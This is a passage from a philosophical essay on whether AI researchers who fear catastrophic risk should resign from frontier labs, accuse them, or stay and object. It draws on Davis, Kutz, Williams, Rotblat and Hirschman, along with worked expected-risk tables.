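Ronald Duska, another business ethicist, denied that loyalty was a problem at all. According to an Oxford University Press chapter summary for an ethics textbook, he held that no one can owe loyalty to a company. He may well be right about companies, but Coxon could still have owed something to the people he had worked with, and an unfounded accusation would still wrong them.

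Coxon was rather careful about loyalty, but this weakened his accusation. The emails and screenshots Forlini asked for would have been better proof, but Coxon would have had to betray his colleagues' confidence and possibly break his contract to supply them. The demand that departing researchers be loyal often conflicts with the demand that they prove everything they say.

A researcher can avoid some of this conflict by basing the accusation on public facts. Coxon could have written that Anthropic was working towards superintelligence without a plan for controlling it. The head of alignment science publicly confirmed that much within a day, and the accusation would not have published a colleague's private remark. Readers could still disagree about whether continuing without a plan was wrong, but they would know what Anthropic was accused of doing.

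Bok's definition also helps separate wrong from harm. The neglect she describes is already happening when the whistleblower speaks, but it only has to *threaten* the public interest. Someone who accepts her definition can therefore ask Coxon to identify neglect without asking him to wait until someone is harmed.

### Vagueness in other statements

Sharma's letter attracted more ridicule than Coxon's thread. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* called it one of the wackiest letters "you'll ever read" and mocked its footnotes. *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns*, published in Armageddon Prose, a minor commentator's newsletter, dismissed it as "milquetoast, self-serving."

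Vagueness is a much smaller fault in a letter that accuses almost nobody. Sharma didn't have to prove anything to tell his colleagues that the world was in peril and that he would like to write poetry. His only questionable sentence was about pressures at Anthropic. Readers could take it as a hint that the company was sacrificing safety, and Anthropic had no way to rebut a hint. Giving an example or leaving the sentence out would have been fairer to his colleagues.

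Robinson's essay is far less open to this kind of criticism. He criticised the practice of iterative deployment, made a claim about missing expertise that OpenAI could check, and told labs what to do instead, though he reported no broken rule or promise. Coxon might have drawn much milder complaints if he had given as much practical detail, even without any misconduct to reveal.

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the AI industry its chips. He called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and not based on science, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. He put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0 percent. Attack of the Fanboy points out that no scientific model can currently establish whether the risk is zero, 5 percent or 10 percent. That is a fair objection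 to presenting 10 percent as a measurement, and a stronger one to Huang's zero, which claims complete certainty.

Huang also suggested that some people promoting these fears had political goals or wanted attention. According to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, he described the fears as a way for the cybersecurity sector to win business. This is an accusation too, so a rule that Coxon must point to a specific wrong before blaming two companies would apply equally to Huang when he blames a whole industry.

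The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds a more moderate position. Attack of the Fanboy lists him, with the AI researchers Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, among those who doubt that today's neural networks show uncontrollable superintelligence to be imminent. This disagreement about timing matters a good deal to the charge of recklessness. A company can reasonably build better models now and study how to control them as it goes if superintelligence is forty years away, but the same conduct looks much worse if it is two years away. Someone can think Coxon was wrong about the date, and therefore unfair to Anthropic, without thinking that he invented the danger.

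### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

A broken written commitment seems a sensible middle standard, since outsiders can check for one before anyone has been hurt. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a useful test of this standard because Anthropic changed the policy publicly.

The rewrite that removed the pledge to pause took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Attack of the Fanboy writes that the company "walked back a core safety commitment," which leaves open whether it broke one.

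Being open about a change doesn't always make it acceptable. Suppose a friend promises to drive you to hospital on Monday and tells you on Sunday that he has changed his mind. He has been honest, and the notice may help you find a taxi, but he has still broken his promise, because only you could release him from it. A shop that shortens its returns period for future purchases breaks no promise, but it would break one if it applied the new rule to a coat you bought last week.

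Anthropic's pledge resembled both. The company called the document a policy and issued it in numbered versions, so readers had reason to expect revisions. But a pledge to pause only matters when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and a company that may drop the pledge at that point hasn't promised much. Anthropic's reason for the change was losing ground to less cautious rivals, which is the sort of disadvantage the pledge appeared to commit it to accepting. Perhaps the company had expected its rivals to make and keep similar pledges. If so, its circumstances really had changed, which would be a reason to judge it less harshly.

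The strength of a complaint about the change depends largely on whether the person making it had relied on the old text. A researcher who turned down another job because Anthropic had promised to pause has a reasonable complaint, and perhaps so does a legislator who thought the pledge made a law less urgent. Zarkesh was in a good position to object because he had joined more than a year before the change. Coxon arrived in about May 2026, when the new policy was already in force and public. He could hardly have accused Anthropic of breaking its word to him, though he could have called the policy inadequate.

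Someone leaving Anthropic would therefore need to word the accusation carefully. Anyone with the two texts can show that the company *dropped* its pledge. To say that it *broke a promise*, a critic has to argue that people were entitled to rely on the pledge and that Anthropic couldn't release itself from it. Saying that Anthropic *violated its policy* would be more serious still, because it would mean that the company's safeguards fell short while the old text applied and that the company carried on anyway. A critic can't establish that by comparing the texts, and an outsider would probably need evidence from inside the company.

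I think the rewrite was a specific act that a departing researcher could fairly criticise by name, and that "broke a promise" is a defensible but disputable description of it. The larger problem is that broken commitments are a poor standard on their own, because a lab that has promised nothing can't break a promise. Critics who count only broken commitments would look most kindly on the labs that promise least, which would give every lab a reason to promise less. Specific wrongs must also include acts such as misleading the public about a test or ignoring a known fault.

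### Waiting until somebody has been hurt

The obvious objection to this view is that the evidence it requires would come too late. With most products, a first accident is terrible but leaves people alive to learn from it. Engineers examine the wreckage, courts award damages and the next model is safer. Huang's preferred approach partly depends on this, since he argues that AI companies already answer to existing laws on product liability and cybersecurity. Fear of lawsuits can make a company careful in advance, but nobody could sue over a system that killed everyone.

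This reply refutes the demand for a specific harm, but it is much weaker against the demand for a specific wrong, because a wrong can occur before any harm does. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. They had a definite concern about the rubber seals, and managers could have acted on it while all seven astronauts were still alive. Similarly, a researcher who learns that her lab has concealed a failed safety test doesn't have to wait for the model to hurt anybody before accusing the lab.

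Some dangers may arise without a specific wrong. Three labs could each keep every promise, run every test and publish every result, and still build a system none of them can control because each was afraid of coming second. No employee at any of them would have a skipped test to report. This is close to the danger Coxon described, and a rule that let people speak only about specific wrongs would have kept him from warning about it.

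A defender of the view can avoid that result by separating warnings from accusations. Employees at those three labs could say that the race was likely to end in disaster and that governments should stop it, without calling their managers irresponsible. Benton came close to this when he explained that his argument was not about one particular company. Hinton warned the public about AI while saying that Google had acted very responsibly. If Coxon had done the same, he could have kept nearly all of his argument, though fewer people would probably have paid attention to it.

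But I doubt Coxon would accept this as a mere change of wording. He thinks joining the race is itself the wrong, and that people who see the danger and go ahead are responsible for doing so. He lacked an agreed standard by which Anthropic's decision to compete was wrong, and demanding particulars can't supply one. It can only require him to say clearly which decision he is condemning and why he thinks the company had a better choice. He did better at identifying the decision than at explaining why another choice was better.

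### Leaving without accusing

This view doesn't restrict leaving, since De George wrote about when workers may take their concerns to the public, and Bok about sounding an alarm. It also allows people to publish honest reasons. Forlini even saw some value in Coxon's lack of detail, since it might make it easier for others to say they are uncomfortable without taking on a burden of proof.

The view may still affect when somebody leaves. A researcher can take a complaint to her managers and then to the board only while she works there. If she means to accuse the company after leaving, she should normally raise the complaint with them and hear their response before she resigns.

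## The view that taking part in an unacceptable risk is reason enough

When Jacob Coxon first felt that he had to leave, he was thinking about his own share in the work, and somebody can think that without having seen any misconduct. People who hold this view consider it reason enough to leave. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Exposing people to a grave risk without their consent can wrong them, even if the harm never comes.
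2. An employee who knowingly advances the work that creates the risk shares in that wrong.
3. A person may therefore stop doing the work, and perhaps must.

On this view, the undertaking itself is the wrong, so the argument doesn't depend on a specific harm or a broken promise. But an employee could agree that her lab is wronging the public, and that she has a share in that wrong, and still think she should stay and try to change the lab.

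### Whether a risk can wrong people before it harms them

In *Is risk a harm?*, the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein (2003) describes a driver who speeds down a small street where children are playing, a doctor who operates drunk, and a pilot who flies a plane full of passengers without enough sleep. Even if nobody is hurt, most people would still say that all three did wrong, but philosophers disagree about why.

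Finkelstein answers that exposure to risk is itself a harm. If she is right, a reckless lab may already have harmed everyone on Earth. But this would hardly count as a specific harm. Coxon's critics ask who has suffered, and they probably wouldn't be satisfied to hear that everyone is now slightly worse off.

Rowe disagrees with Finkelstein in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*. He concentrates on "pure" risks, which never lead to the harm and which the people exposed never learn about. A patient who recovers fully, and never finds out that his surgeon was drunk, seems to have lost nothing. Scheuerman, in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, similarly argues that risk alone doesn't set back anyone's interests, and that courts shouldn't award compensation for it. One can accept her conclusion and still condemn the surgeon, since the hospital has good reason to dismiss him even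 though a court may have nothing to compensate the patient for.

AI makes Finkelstein's answer harder to defend. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, discusses risk in the statistical sense of how often a harm follows a certain kind of act. He denies that imposing such a risk should be a tort or a crime, at least if those require harm. There aren't even statistics for superintelligence, since nobody has built it. A 10 percent chance of extinction expresses how strongly somebody expects extinction on the evidence, and it is odd to say that this expectation has already damaged anyone.

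The argument doesn't need the claim that risk is a harm. A man who secretly reads his sister's diary and puts it back wrongs her even if she never suffers for it. John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, tries to show that imposing a risk can wrong people in a comparable way. Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a review of his work, explains that he counts imposing a risk as prima facie wrong, meaning wrong unless something justifies it. He appeals to autonomy rather than to the fear a risk causes, because he wants to explain what is wrong with the risk itself. Roughly, somebody who buries a mine under one of several paths across a field leaves other people fewer safe ways to cross, whether or not they would have used that path.

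Oberdiek's idea fits extinction rather well, because nobody can move away from a superintelligence as people can move away from a nuclear reactor, at some expense. A critic could answer that if the mine turns out to be a dud, everyone was free to cross safely all along. But the people crossing would have been safe only by luck, and they could reasonably resent the person who took that chance with their safety.

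Smith, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, describes the difficulty in terms of rights. If one person exposes another to a serious risk and no harm follows, severe punishment might still be legitimate, even though the second person's right not to suffer harm is intact. The obvious explanation is that people also have a right not to be put at risk by others, but a right against every risk would forbid almost everything.

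### The objection that all useful activity is risky

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Imposing Risks* (1986), imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She held that she ought not to have caused the death, but that turning on the stove was permissible. Cooking, driving and building all put other people in some danger without their consent. If that were enough to make an activity wrong, it would be wrong to run a bakery, not just an AI lab.

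Part of the reply is that the size of the risk matters. A stove is very unlikely to kill a neighbour, while a drunk surgeon puts his patient in serious danger. This explains the easy cases, but it doesn't settle how large a risk must be to be unacceptable, and it doesn't help much with a small chance of an enormous disaster.

Consent also matters. A surgeon can ask a patient to accept the dangers of an operation, but a lab can't ask eight billion people to accept the risks it creates. Requiring everyone's agreement wouldn't be sensible either, since one person could then veto any new power station. Societies usually rely instead on a public authority that can hear objections and refuse permission. When Coxon complains that a private company should not be making this bet, part of the objection is that no such authority has approved it. Even if one government did, most of the people at risk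 would still have no vote.

It also matters who benefits. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone benefits from the roads. A factory owner who keeps the profits while the neighbours breathe the fumes has a much weaker excuse. AI falls somewhere between these cases. Investors and employees stand to gain first, but a medicine developed with AI could save people who own no shares, and someone with a fatal illness might gladly accept some risk to get it sooner. Both the labs and their critics can therefore use this reply.

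Another defence is Anthropic's argument for having a careful lab at the front. If it is right, the company may reduce the danger on balance, as an ambulance driver might by speeding to a dying patient. Pedestrians can forgive the driver for the risk if they have reason to believe there is a patient. Much of the dispute between Anthropic and people such as Shaya Zarkesh is about whether having Anthropic at the front has a comparable benefit.

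Researchers also have to judge a risk before they know how things will turn out. According to a later review on Jotwell, Oberdiek criticises Thomson for relying on the actual facts, which people may learn only afterwards. Oberdiek judges a risk by what a reasonable person would have made of the evidence available at the time. He also thinks people have a duty to look into the relevant facts before they act.

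By this standard, a good outcome would not vindicate the labs, just as a safe landing doesn't vindicate the pilot who flew without sleep. An employee couldn't excuse herself by avoiding the evidence, but she would not be to blame for a disaster that no reasonable person in her position could have foreseen.

### Expected deaths

Some people try to settle whether a risk is acceptable by multiplying the chance of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. The table does this, assuming for simplicity that eight billion people are alive, that the disaster kills all of them or none, and that there are no offsetting benefits. It leaves out people not yet born.

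| Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10% (1 in 10) | 800 million |
| 1% (1 in 100) | 80 million |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 800,000 |

Evan Hubinger's estimate would put AI in the top row or above it. Even the 0.01 percent risk in the bottom row looks appalling when one counts everybody. For any one person, though, it is roughly an average American's chance of dying on the roads in a year, which most Americans accept without much thought.

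Expected deaths alone are not enough to judge whether a company may go ahead. For one thing, the table omits lives saved. Suppose the AI would also save two million people by finding treatments. If the chance of extinction were 0.01 percent, building it would reduce expected deaths by 1.2 million on balance. If the chance were 1 percent, it would increase them by 78 million. Someone who cares only about expected deaths would have to approve of the first project and reject the second.

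A lower death toll doesn't always make a project permissible. If a drug company secretly tested a medicine on strangers, killed a thousand of them and used the results to save three thousand other people, fewer people would die than if it had done nothing. Most of us would still want its directors in prison, because the people who died never agreed to the trial and the benefit went to others.

The table also counts every death equally, whatever its cause. Road crashes kill more than a million people worldwide each year, more than the expected deaths in the bottom row, but they don't prevent later generations from existing. Anyone who gives weight to those generations will think the table understates the loss, perhaps enormously.

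How a lab changes the risk can matter more than any of this. If a careful lab lowers the chance of extinction from 12 percent to 10, it prevents 160 million expected deaths, even though it is taking part in something terrifying. If it raises the chance from 8 percent to 10, it causes the same number. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

If the risk is 10 percent, it is hard to think of a benefit that would entitle a private company to proceed, unless stopping would be more dangerous. If it is 0.01 percent, reasonable people could disagree, and the answer would probably depend on consent and benefits. The claim that risk can wrong people before it harms them therefore seems sound, but condemning a lab on that basis also requires a view about how large the risk is and what the alternatives are.

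### Davis on complicity

Suppose a lab is wronging the public. It isn't obvious that each of its employees is doing so too. Michael Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, developed the best-known account of how an employee can share in an employer's wrong. According to Davis, a person must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone who represents it, when:

1. what she would reveal comes from her work for an organisation;
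2. she belongs to the organisation voluntarily;
3. she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
4. she believes that her work will contribute, more or less directly, to the wrong if she doesn't reveal what she knows;
5. she has good grounds for both beliefs;
6. both beliefs are true.

Davis does not require a whistleblower to show that anyone will suffer harm or that speaking out will do any good. He reasons that whistleblowers are usually "deeply involved in the activity they reveal," a line quoted in Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing*. An outsider who learns of a danger may have to warn people because she can help them, and an insider has the further reason that she helped create it. Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that this theory treats complicity as wrong in itself, whatever its consequences.

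Davis thought that theories built on preventing harm, such as De George's, fit real whistleblowers badly. Whistleblowers tend to suffer heavily for speaking, sometimes expose wrongs that do no obvious harm, and often fail to prevent harm. His test case was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly testified to a presidential commission after the astronauts had died, so he could not have been trying to save them. Davis's theory can explain why he still had to testify, since his silence would have made him a party to his employer's wrong.

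Coxon easily meets some of Davis's conditions. He worked at Anthropic by choice, he thought the company was acting irresponsibly, and he had good reason to think that pretraining contributed to whatever danger its models pose. It is less clear that he had anything to reveal. Anthropic had already acknowledged the dangers, and telling the public about them again would not have stopped his work from contributing to them. He also has to be right that Anthropic is doing wrong, because Davis makes the duty depend on the facts as well as on sincere belief. An appeal to complicity therefore still needs the argument about risk, since it can extend blame to employees only once somebody has shown that the company deserves it.

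Davis was also writing about a duty to speak rather than a duty to leave. A researcher who resigns quietly stops contributing to the work, but the company keeps the models she helped train. Under Davis's theory, she might still owe the public an explanation.

Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, defends the older approach. He thinks Davis misunderstood it and misread the Challenger disaster and the Ford Pinto case. His main objection is that complicity can't explain why governments protect whistleblowers even when their disclosures damage a company's reputation and lead to workers losing their jobs. This seems right about the public's interest, since people protect whistleblowers because they want to hear about dangers, and they care much less whether an engineer feels implicated. But the objection doesn't show that the engineer is wrong to care about being implicated.

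More oddly, Davis's theory limits whistleblowers to current insiders, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* points out. That excludes former employees such as Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. Zarkesh published his letter about three months after leaving Anthropic, and it would be strange if his responsibility for what he had built there had ended when he left.

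### Kutz and the share that makes no difference

Davis says that an employee's work must contribute to the wrong, but many employees at a large lab could say that theirs barely does. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz examines this excuse using the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Hundreds of bombers took part, and many crews dropped their bombs on a city that was already burning. If one crew had turned back, the same people would probably have died. Holding each airman responsible only for the difference he made would therefore leave hardly anyone responsible for the bombing.

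Kutz holds that people who intentionally take part in a group's wrong are accountable for it, whether or not their own contributions changed the result. They are accountable because each of them means to do a part of what the group is doing together.

Kutz's principle has to be extended somewhat to cover an AI lab, because the crews meant to bomb Dresden, whereas nobody at Anthropic means to kill anyone. A closer comparison might be the crew of a ferry that sails dangerously overloaded. They want the ferry to arrive, but they intend it to sail, and sailing in that condition itself wrongs the passengers. Similarly, a pretraining researcher intends to help build a more capable model. If building it is an unacceptable gamble, she intends to take part in that gamble, even if she hopes it turns out well. This doesn't make her as blameworthy as the executive who decided to build the model.

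An employee's share of the risk may not be negligible even if we reject Kutz's view and count only the difference each person makes. Suppose that over several years one researcher raises the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million. Nobody could detect this, yet with eight billion people alive, it comes to 80 expected deaths. She might reply that the company would have hired someone else. That would reduce the figure, though Kutz would still hold her accountable for her part. But by the same arithmetic, a researcher who lowers the risk by as much has a strong reason to stay.

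### Safety work and capability work

Safety researchers at a lab can say that they make the project less dangerous. Joe Benton and Josh Engels did safety work, while Coxon and Robert O'Callahan did work that advanced AI, so it would be unfair to hold Benton and Engels equally responsible for speeding it up.

Santoro makes a similar point about officials in corrupt institutions in *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*. He argues that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to counteract an unjust practice, and that different roles carry different degrees of responsibility. At a lab, this would put more responsibility on a research director than on a new engineer, and probably more on an engineer who trains models than on one who tests them for dangerous behaviour.

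But safety work can't always be separated from commercial work. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, partly to make AI follow human wishes. It also made chatbots far more useful and helped to sell them. A safety test can lead a company to hold a model back or give the company the confidence to release it. Work that makes a model safer is harder to defend if the company wouldn't have released the model without it.

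A safety researcher can ask what the lab would do if her team stopped work. If it would release the same models with weaker safeguards, her work makes the public safer, and complicity gives her little reason to leave. If it would have to delay the models, she may be helping to make possible the harm she fears. She may not know which is true, and the answer could differ between models. A job title is therefore a poor guide to responsibility, though complicity generally gives safety researchers a weaker reason to leave than it gives people who make models more powerful.

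### George the chemist

In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams invented a chemist called George to show that a person's own part in something can matter even when refusing makes the outcome worse. George has a doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the research will continue without him, and that if he refuses, the post will probably go to a man with no such scruples, who will pursue the research more zealously.

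A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare, would apparently have to tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams objected with what is called the integrity argument. He thought each person is specially responsible for what he himself does, as opposed to what others do. George's opposition to these weapons is among the commitments that make up his life, and Williams thought it unreasonable to expect him to drop it whenever other people's plans made that useful.

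A researcher at an AI lab is in much the same position if she thinks the work is reckless and expects a more eager colleague to replace her. Williams would let her give weight to the fact that she would be the one doing the work. She would not have to prove that her resignation made the world safer.

George is often accused of caring more about avoiding wrongdoing himself than about results. If his zealous replacement develops a weapon sooner and it kills people, George's integrity will not have helped them. This objection is strong when the results are clear, and Williams partly accepted it. In a companion case, twenty captives will die unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, which would save the other nineteen. Williams suspected that Jim should shoot, but denied that this was as obvious as utilitarians make it seem.

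The charge of clean hands is therefore most serious against a safety researcher who has good evidence that her presence prevents disasters. If one of those disasters were human extinction, she would be weighing her integrity against a great many lives. The charge is weaker against someone in Coxon's former job, who would have to keep making models more capable in the hope of an indirect benefit that may not come. People who enjoy their work and hold valuable shares also have reasons to overestimate the chance of that benefit.

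Refusing to take part isn't necessarily vanity. George could be thinking about people choking on gas rather than about himself. Likewise, a researcher who resigns because she can't bear to help endanger strangers is concerned about those strangers, even if her resignation does little for them.

### Joseph Rotblat's departure

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, more than six months before the first test. He described his reasons in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He recalls convincing himself that the only way to stop the Germans from using one was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He did not expect his own side to use it, even against Germany.

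In March 1944, Rotblat was living at Los Alamos with James Chadwick, a senior British physicist on the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, came to dinner and remarked that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, and he felt "the sense of betrayal of an ally." The physicist Niels Bohr told Rotblat that he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West.

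Rotblat didn't leave at once. He was, in his own words, "very unhappy about having to work on it," but he thought the Germans might still find a shortcut, according to the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. Late in 1944 he learned that they had given up trying to build a bomb, and he asked to go home to Britain.

The authorities made it unpleasant for Rotblat to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the main claims were made up, and the chief admitted that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. According to the New York Review of Books, security officials also threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues. He and Chadwick agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.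 He sailed on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat made no protest when he left, and his colleagues heard a false reason. Forty years later, the *Bulletin* presented his essay as the first time he had explained why he left. In the meantime he had spoken publicly about nuclear weapons. He moved into medical physics, helped to organise a travelling exhibition about atomic energy, and became a leading figure in the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together to reduce the nuclear threat. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation in 1995. He did all this without accusing his former colleagues at Los Alamos.

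Rotblat's case shows that a person can have a serious moral reason to leave before the work has harmed anyone. His reason was more specific than a general dread of the bomb. He had accepted a dreadful project for one purpose, and he left when that purpose no longer applied. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

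Rotblat asked why other scientists who had feared Germany did not leave too. The most common answer was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought a bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists weren't troubled at all. The argument about American lives is much better than the others, and someone who believed it could have stayed with a clear conscience.

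A researcher who joined a frontier lab to keep less careful people from winning the race might ask herself Rotblat's question. The comparison doesn't automatically favour leaving, because the rival AI labs are still in the race, whereas Germany had dropped out. If she still believes that a careful lab needs to lead, she is in Rotblat's position early in 1944, when he was unhappy but thought his reason still held. If she comes to agree with Zarkesh that her company is speeding up the race, she no longer has that reason to stay, much as Rotblat no longer had his once Germany was out.

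### A permission and a duty

Since a sincere judgement is enough to justify leaving, a researcher doesn't have to show that the risk is 10 percent, that she is taking part in a wrong, or that her leaving will make anyone safer. At most she owes her team reasonable notice, and perhaps a careful handover if she runs something that others depend on for safety.

A duty to leave is much harder to establish. There would have to be good evidence, not just her own fear, that the risk was unacceptable, and her contribution to it would have to outweigh any good she could do by staying. What she would lose by leaving also matters. George had a family to feed, and an AI researcher might lose the right to live in the country where her children go to school. A well-paid person with savings and other offers has less of an excuse for staying.

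Even then, her duty might be to stop doing the work rather than leave the company. O'Callahan saw no practical way to do that at Google, which strengthened his case for resigning. The capabilities researchers Anthropic has moved to safety may have done all they must to avoid complicity, unless even the company's safety work helps it take part in a reckless race.

If the danger obliges a researcher to resign, it presumably also obliges colleagues who have the same evidence and do the same kind of work, so those who stay are doing wrong. A researcher who claims a duty to leave is therefore accusing them, and she owes them the care that any accusation requires. If she says only that she could no longer take part, she accuses none of them and can leave open whether those who share her fears are right to keep their jobs.

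## The view that those who disagree should stay and object

Evan Hubinger replied "Jacob is correct here" to Coxon's thread, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and continued to lead alignment science at Anthropic. Coxon had called on other staff to rethink their work, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported, but someone can do so and still decide to stay.

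People who hold this view think Hubinger may have chosen better than Coxon, because they expect a lab to make worse decisions about risk once everyone who objects has left. This argument doesn't support staying if someone shares Hubinger's fears but never mentions them at work.

### Reasons people have given

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent years studying catastrophic risk from AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic in late 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic*, he wrote that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence at a level of risk that a prudent civilisation would accept. He still joined to help design the character of Anthropic's models, because he expected to do more good than harm there.

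Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic the same year, had set out part of the case for careful labs in *Racing Through a Minefield* (2022). It compares AI developers to teams racing across a minefield, where one team's misstep can kill everybody. A careful team can look for a safe path and warn the others about mines, which is hard to do from the edge of the field.

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, as saying that he first hoped to make safety "trustless," meaning that it would not depend on anybody's good intentions. When that failed, Hassabis worked to build trust with Google's leaders so that he could help decide safety questions as they came up.

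Carlsmith could be right to stay even if no manager ever listened to him, as long as his work made the models safer. Hassabis's reason is much more vulnerable, because it fails if the other decision-makers overrule him whenever it matters.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wants staff to object "loudly and clearly," and sometimes to quit and speak in public. He thinks this works partly because many people at the labs want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear that staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. He thinks managers listen to the employees who stay because those employees could still leave.

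### Hirschman on leaving and objecting

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Albert Hirschman, 1970) explains how leaving and objecting depend on each other. Hirschman began with the Nigerian railway, which kept giving poor service even though it was losing customers to trucks. An economist would normally expect lost business to force an improvement. Hirschman thought the managers felt little pressure to improve because the customers who would have complained hardest had switched to trucks, and public money covered the railway's losses.

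The researchers who first notice a problem at a lab and care most about it are often the ones who could argue best for fixing it. They can also usually find other work quickly, so the lab could lose them when it most needs their objections. In 2021, a group of people worried about safety left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which left OpenAI with a new competitor and fewer people who might have restrained it.

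But Hirschman did not conclude that people should never leave, because the possibility of exit gives voice some of its force. A manager can safely ignore a complaint from someone who will stay whatever happens, but has to answer a valued employee who might leave. Voice works best when people can leave but are not too quick to, since those who leave at the first disappointment never object. Hirschman used "loyalty" for the attachment that keeps people in place long enough to object.

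Hirschman's argument changes when people cannot escape what an organisation produces by leaving it. A customer can escape a declining shoe shop by switching to another, but a parent who moves a child out of a failing state school still has to live among the people that school educates. Hirschman called such harms public evils. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be an extreme example, because a researcher would be in as much danger from it after leaving Anthropic as before.

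She therefore still has a reason to care what the lab does, and Hirschman thought that people in this position would naturally resign in protest and then fight from outside. Leaving quietly does the least about the danger, because she gives up her influence and is still at risk. It may still make sense for someone who is leaving to avoid complicity.

Hirschman also saw how this reasoning can trap people. If an organisation could do enormous damage, even a tiny influence over it seems worth keeping, and more so as the organisation gets worse. He had in mind officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in President Lyndon Johnson's administration. Their colleagues could tame a doubter by treating him as the official dissenter. They heard him out, knowing roughly what he would say, and carried on with the war. This let the doubter feel he had done his duty while his colleagues felt they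 had considered the other side.

A researcher who thinks this way will treat every alarming new model as another reason to stay. It would help her to write down in advance what would make her leave, such as the release of a model that had failed a safety test, and show the note to a friend outside the company. Good intentions are probably not enough protection. Shaya Zarkesh did not see how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left Anthropic.

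### What a replacement would do

Whether staying makes the public safer depends partly on who would take the job next. Suppose a safety researcher tries to work this out. The numbers below are invented, and one unit is a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of human extinction.

Suppose a researcher's safety work at a lab lowers the risk from AI by 10 units in a year. Her work also makes the lab's models easier to sell, which speeds up the race and raises the risk by 4 units, so on balance she lowers it by 6. If she leaves, the lab will hire somebody less worried, who will lower the risk by 6 units and raise it by 5, a net reduction of 1. She could lower it by another 3 units working for an outside evaluator. Leaving would therefore reduce the risk by 4 units and staying by 6, so she should stay if risk is all she cares about.

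The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Risk reduction if she stays | Risk reduction if she leaves | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Stay, by 2 |
| The lab doesn't replace her | 6 | 0 + 3 = 3 | Stay, by 3 |
| Her replacement is as good as she is | 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Leave, by 3 |
| Her work speeds the lab up by 7 units instead of 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Leave, by 1 |

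"Someone else would do it" can be a reason for a safety researcher to leave, although people usually say it to defend staying. If somebody equally careful takes over her job, she is free to do useful work elsewhere. The 9 in the table is a little too high, since a replacement that good was probably already doing something useful.

For a researcher who makes models more capable, the phrase applies in the usual way. Suppose he raises the risk by 8 units a year and a keener replacement would raise it by 9. Staying then looks slightly better, as taking the job does for George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's thought experiment. But if the lab needs six months to fill the post, the replacement adds only 4.5 units in the first year, and leaving is better by 3.5. Labs compete hard for such researchers, so a six-month gap isn't far-fetched.

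These sums leave out the value of objecting, which is the view's main reason for staying. Suppose the safety researcher has a one in a hundred chance each year of persuading the lab to hold back a dangerous model, and that this would lower the risk by 500 units. Her objections are then worth an average of 5 units a year, which is enough to reverse the last row of the table. If her chance is really one in ten thousand, they are worth 0.05 units, which is too little to reverse any row. Nobody has measured this chance, and the person estimating it often likes her job, which may lead her to overestimate it.

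### What a dissenting employee owes

Someone who stays to object has to do it properly, and two professional bodies have described much of what that involves. The Association for Computing Machinery, in its *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2018), asks computing professionals to report signs of risk that might lead to harm. It says whistleblowing may be necessary if their leaders don't act, but warns that misguided reports can also do harm, so people should assess the situation carefully first.

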